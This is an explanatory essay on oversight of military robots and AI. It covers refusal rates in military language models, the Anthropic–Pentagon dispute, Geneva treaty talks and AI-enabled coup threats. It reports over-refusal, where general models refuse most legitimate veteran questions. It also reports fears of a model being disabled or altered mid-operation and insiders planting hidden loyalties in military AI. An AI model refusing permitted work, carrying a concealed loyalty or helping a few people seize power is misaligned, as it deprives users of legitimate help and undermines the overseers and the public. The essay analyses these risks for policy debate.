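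Some developers want military AI to refuse less. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), by FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at the defence company EdgeRunner AI, reports that some general models refused over 95 percent of a set of sensitive questions that army veterans considered legitimate. The paper argues for military models that never refuse. This argument has some merit for models that answer soldiers' questions, but the same policy would be risky for a model that controls a weapon.

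In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine which always obeys may be unsafe. They want robots to give reasons for refusing and to let people overrule some refusals. A user who accepts liability could overrule a refusal made on legal grounds, but not one that protects bystanders, who have not agreed to the risk. This makes sense for the taxis and nursing robots in their examples, but it doesn't work for a weapon, which is supposed to endanger the people around its target if they are enemy soldiers. The weapon would have to tell bystanders from soldiers, which no current system can do reliably.

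Mistaken refusals would soon be a problem. Suppose one order in a thousand is unlawful, and a robot refuses 90 percent of unlawful orders but also 5 percent of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would refuse nine unlawful ones and about 500 lawful ones. Soldiers would get used to overruling it, and enemies would learn to stage situations that make it refuse. A short list of fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking the coordinates of hospitals, would cause far fewer false alarms, but it would not prevent a massacre in a village that wasn't on the list.

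A robot could also warn soldiers instead of refusing. War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical "Thompson drone" that would tell troops when the people in front of them appeared to be unarmed civilians. A false warning would delay the troops by a few seconds, so the drone could issue warnings even when the evidence was uncertain. These warnings might well prevent killings that result from confusion or panic, but a commander who intended to kill civilians could ignore them.

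## Who could inspect or stop military robots?

If a robot can't reliably tell when to refuse an order, people have to catch the bad orders and the faulty robots. To do that, they need to know what the robots are doing and have the power to stop them. Regulators, courts and customers have some of that knowledge and power when the robots are civilian, but people outside the military have much less when the robots are military.

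### What outsiders can find out

The table compares a driverless taxi in California with an armed robot in the US military.

| | Driverless taxi | Armed military robot |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | The company must report collisions to regulators, who publish much of the data | The service investigates and chooses what to publish |
| Defects | Recall notices are public | The service can ground or repair the robots without telling the public |
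| Injuries | Victims can sue and demand internal documents | Soldiers usually cannot sue, and the government can withhold secrets from a court |
| Independent tests | Anyone can ride in it, film it and compare its record with human drivers' | Only testers whom the Pentagon admits can try it |

Foreign civilians have even less legal recourse than soldiers. The main law that lets people sue the US government for injuries excludes claims over wartime combat and anything that happens abroad.

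Civilian oversight has gaps too. Cruise hid the worst part of its San Francisco accident from federal investigators, and in 2022 Waymo won a court ruling that let it keep parts of its California permit application secret. Makers of household robots don't have to file collision reports as robotaxi companies do, but researchers can buy a household robot and take it apart, which is hard to do with a Switchblade drone. In wartime, the enemy sometimes inspects military robots, and much of what the public knows about Russia's V2U drone comes from Ukraine's military intelligence agency.

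### Can the Pentagon see inside what it buys?

*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, describes military AI as a possible "triple" black box. Engineers often cannot explain why a neural network produced a particular output, and secrecy hides how the military uses the system. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls that combination a double black box. The company that sells the system can add a third layer, because it may own the software and limit what the military can see.

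The public gets only fragments of information about military AI. The Pentagon reportedly had more than 800 unclassified AI projects in 2023, but it keeps its AI inventories secret. Contract databases give basic details of a deal but little information about whether the product worked. About half of the flexible agreements that the Pentagon favours for prototypes go to groups of companies, and it sometimes does not disclose which companies belong to them. Freedom of information law also lets agencies withhold trade secrets.

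It would be more serious if the Pentagon could not inspect these systems either. Toh and Ayoub's best evidence of this is a September 2025 Army memo about a battlefield communications system by Anduril, Palantir, Microsoft and others. The memo described "critical deficiencies", including that the Army could not control what users could see or do. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately. The Pentagon has also relied on Scale AI, one of its language-model suppliers, to develop a method for testing such models, and industry leaders want "mature" vendors to certify their own testing.

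One memo about a problem the Army says it fixed does not show that the Pentagon usually lacks information about its systems, and the Brennan Center campaigns for tighter rules. Testers can learn a lot from a system's behaviour without seeing its code, but they will find only the faults they think to look for. If they could see the training data for a drone that hunts launchers, they might notice that it contained no fire engines. Toh and Ayoub want the Pentagon to negotiate rights to such data. The best time is before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

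### What Congress can find out and forbid

The Pentagon must now tell Congress when it skips its own review of autonomous weapons. Under the fiscal 2026 defence act, as reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver of Directive 3000.09, which requires the review, or its successor. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it will last. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

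The duty to notify Congress is useful but narrow. The committees may hear about a weapon a month after soldiers have started using it. If the Pentagon rewrites the directive so that fewer weapons need senior review, it will need fewer waivers and Congress will get fewer notices.

In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ruben Gallego asked about that rewrite. Besides the danger to troops and civilians, he raised a diplomatic risk. An enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally closes its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk, whether it had briefed its allies, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had anyone working on civilian harm. He requested answers within two weeks, but a senator's letter cannot compel a reply.

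Congress could restrict military robots by statute. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18–9 for a fiscal 2027 defence bill containing a provision from Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, on "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the provision would write the 2023 directive's policy into law, so the Pentagon could not drop it in an update. Kelly still voted against the bill because of its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's conduct over the war with Iran.

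Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a bill that would require a weapon's operators to be able to supervise it, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target and keep a repository of failures and near misses. The bill would ban the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not ban autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

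The repository may be the most valuable part, because it would preserve records of failures that units and manufacturers now tend to lose. The rule on intervention is harder to apply, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot take new orders, and it isn't clear whether limits set before launch would satisfy it. None of this is law yet, because the defence bill is still held up in the Senate.

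### Can a supplier say no?

The best test so far of whether a company can limit the military's use of its AI concerns Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Claude does not fly drones, but developers are starting to use language models to pass commanders' orders to machines. Toh and Ayoub report that a team led by the software company Applied Intuition, whose entry in a $100 million Pentagon contest was successful, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken orders into instructions for a drone swarm.

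American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27, 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

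Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called partly autonomous weapons vital and wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. He objected that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

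The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and commanders should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The dispute was mainly about who decides how the military uses Claude, since the Pentagon has said, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, that it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes.

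When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company and labelled it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts reached different decisions.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here". She also found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon is running it.

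On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority thought it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. In *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Huamani (2026) quotes the majority's fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work. That fear is easier to defend than the fear of remote sabotage, because a company controls how it trains its next model.

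The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* on November 20 that the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

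Whoever wins, the case shows that a supplier's limits are a weak check. Anthropic's limits were only a promise in a contract. The company could not enforce them or see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might have learned of a breach from the press. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A supplier's refusal changes what an army can do only if the other good suppliers also refuse, or if the one that refuses is far ahead of them.

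A remote off switch would give a supplier a much stronger check. Few armies would accept one, because the supplier, or anyone who hacked it, could then halt a war that a legislature had approved.

### The talks in Geneva

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

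A UN arms review conference ended on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and countries will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that support a binding agreement or are open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology.

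In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that the text at about 2 a.m. would have had countries "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks supporters should now pursue one elsewhere.

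A treaty banning military robots would have precedents. Countries agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and without the United States, Russia or China. Those bans changed how many armies behave, but not the armies most likely to build advanced robots.

A treaty would be difficult to verify even if every country signed it. An inspector can recognise a cluster bomb by looking at it, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether the software waits for an operator to confirm the target. An army could change that with an update after the inspector has left. Inspectors would need access to software and logs, which armies and their suppliers guard closely.

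### Does a person's approval make attacks safer?

Many proposals for human control require a person to approve each attack. Critics answer that people die during the wait. If approval takes 30 seconds and an enemy mortar fires ten rounds a minute, five more rounds land before anyone can shoot back. If 200 drones attack a base together and ten operators each need 15 seconds per target, the operators will need five minutes to approve every target, and most of the drones will have arrived by then. This is a strong argument for automatic defences against incoming objects, which Directive 3000.09 already exempts from senior review.

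The case for autonomous weapons is weaker where the targets are people. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, so he gave permission to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He still thinks a person should make such decisions. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that in close combat a soldier has to judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

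His story shows that somebody took responsibility, because he told his commander at once that the decision had been his. It does not show that people make fewer mistakes, since he had every advantage and was wrong. He accepts that software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's software correctly identified tanks about 60 percent of the time in good conditions and 30 percent in snow, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. Newer software is probably better, but there is no equally clear public comparison.

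Human approval also protects nobody if the person approves without checking. Israel's army has used a system called Lavender to score how likely people in Gaza are to belong to armed groups. The army says analysts check the results against other sources, but some accepted Lavender's recommendations without corroboration, according to press investigations that Toh and Ayoub cite. An approver needs time, separate information and permission to say no, all of which take away some of the speed that made the software attractive.

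### Could robots help someone seize power?

Anyone who wants to take over a country by force needs some soldiers to take part and others to stand aside. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to keep Algeria French. Conscripts heard President de Gaulle on their transistor radios, many refused to follow the generals, and the coup collapsed within days. Robots that obey whoever holds the codes would not have refused because of a broadcast.

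Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a head of state could have military AI built to obey him personally, or that an insider could plant a hidden loyalty that ordinary tests would miss. An army would not have to be fully automated first, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. In a January 2026 essay that became part of the court record, Amodei similarly feared that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and he called for firm limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

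The danger depends on how many people a robotic force still needs. If 10,000 armed drones each need a crew of three, a plotter has to win over or deceive 30,000 people. If one person can supervise 100 drones, the plotter needs only 100 people and could choose them for their loyalty.

Davidson and his colleagues want AI that refuses to help with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and control divided so that no one person commands too large a share of the robots. Legal scholars including Cullen O'Keefe similarly argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that governments should use only AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders. Robots cannot yet judge legality reliably, so a geographic lock might be more practical. It would prevent armed robots from operating inside their own country unless two separate authorities released them. The lock would slow the response to an invasion, and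 it would fail if coup plotters controlled either the second authority or the software.

One objection is that human soldiers are not a dependable safeguard. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful, and soldiers took part in most. Robots that answered only to the lawful government might stop a rebellious colonel, but they would be no help against a president who refused to leave office. Nor does a soldier's refusal always stop an order from being carried out. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders sent theirs in.

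Another objection is that robots that refuse orders give power to whoever writes their rules. The Pentagon made much the same complaint about Anthropic. The objection is a good reason to have a legislature set the rules and outsiders check them, but not a reason to build robots that obey everyone.

There is little risk today that a few people could use armed robots to rule a country. People steer nearly all of Ukraine's ground robots, and others charge, load and repair them. Ruling a country also takes officials, police and workers, whom attack drones can frighten but not replace. The risk would become serious if armed robots could patrol streets for weeks with few people involved. It would be much easier to divide control of such robots before an army bought them than afterwards.

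### Would a civilian lead make oversight stronger?

If companies developed capable robots first, outsiders would know much more about them by the time armies bought any. Regulators would have accident records, courts would have settled some questions of liability, and researchers would have taken the robots apart. Congress could call experts who did not depend on military contracts. If militaries developed the robots first, most of the people who understood them would work for the armed forces or their suppliers.

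Suppliers would also find it easier to refuse the Pentagon. Unlike most weapons companies, a company that earns most of its money from warehouses can survive without the Pentagon's business. But Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, Reuters reports, so even a company with many civilian customers may decide that refusing is too expensive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes other companies to punishment for turning down the Pentagon's demands.

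A robot's public record from civilian use would become less useful once an army changed the robot. A million safe hours in warehouses are good evidence about its motors and balance, but almost none about how it chooses targets after the army has retrained it. The army would keep the new software and its failures secret, as armies do now.

A civilian lead could make a treaty harder to enforce, because any country with a warehouse industry would have robots it could arm. The danger of a seizure of power would also remain. A company that can update a million household robots overnight has a kind of control that no general has today, and its customers don't choose who runs it.
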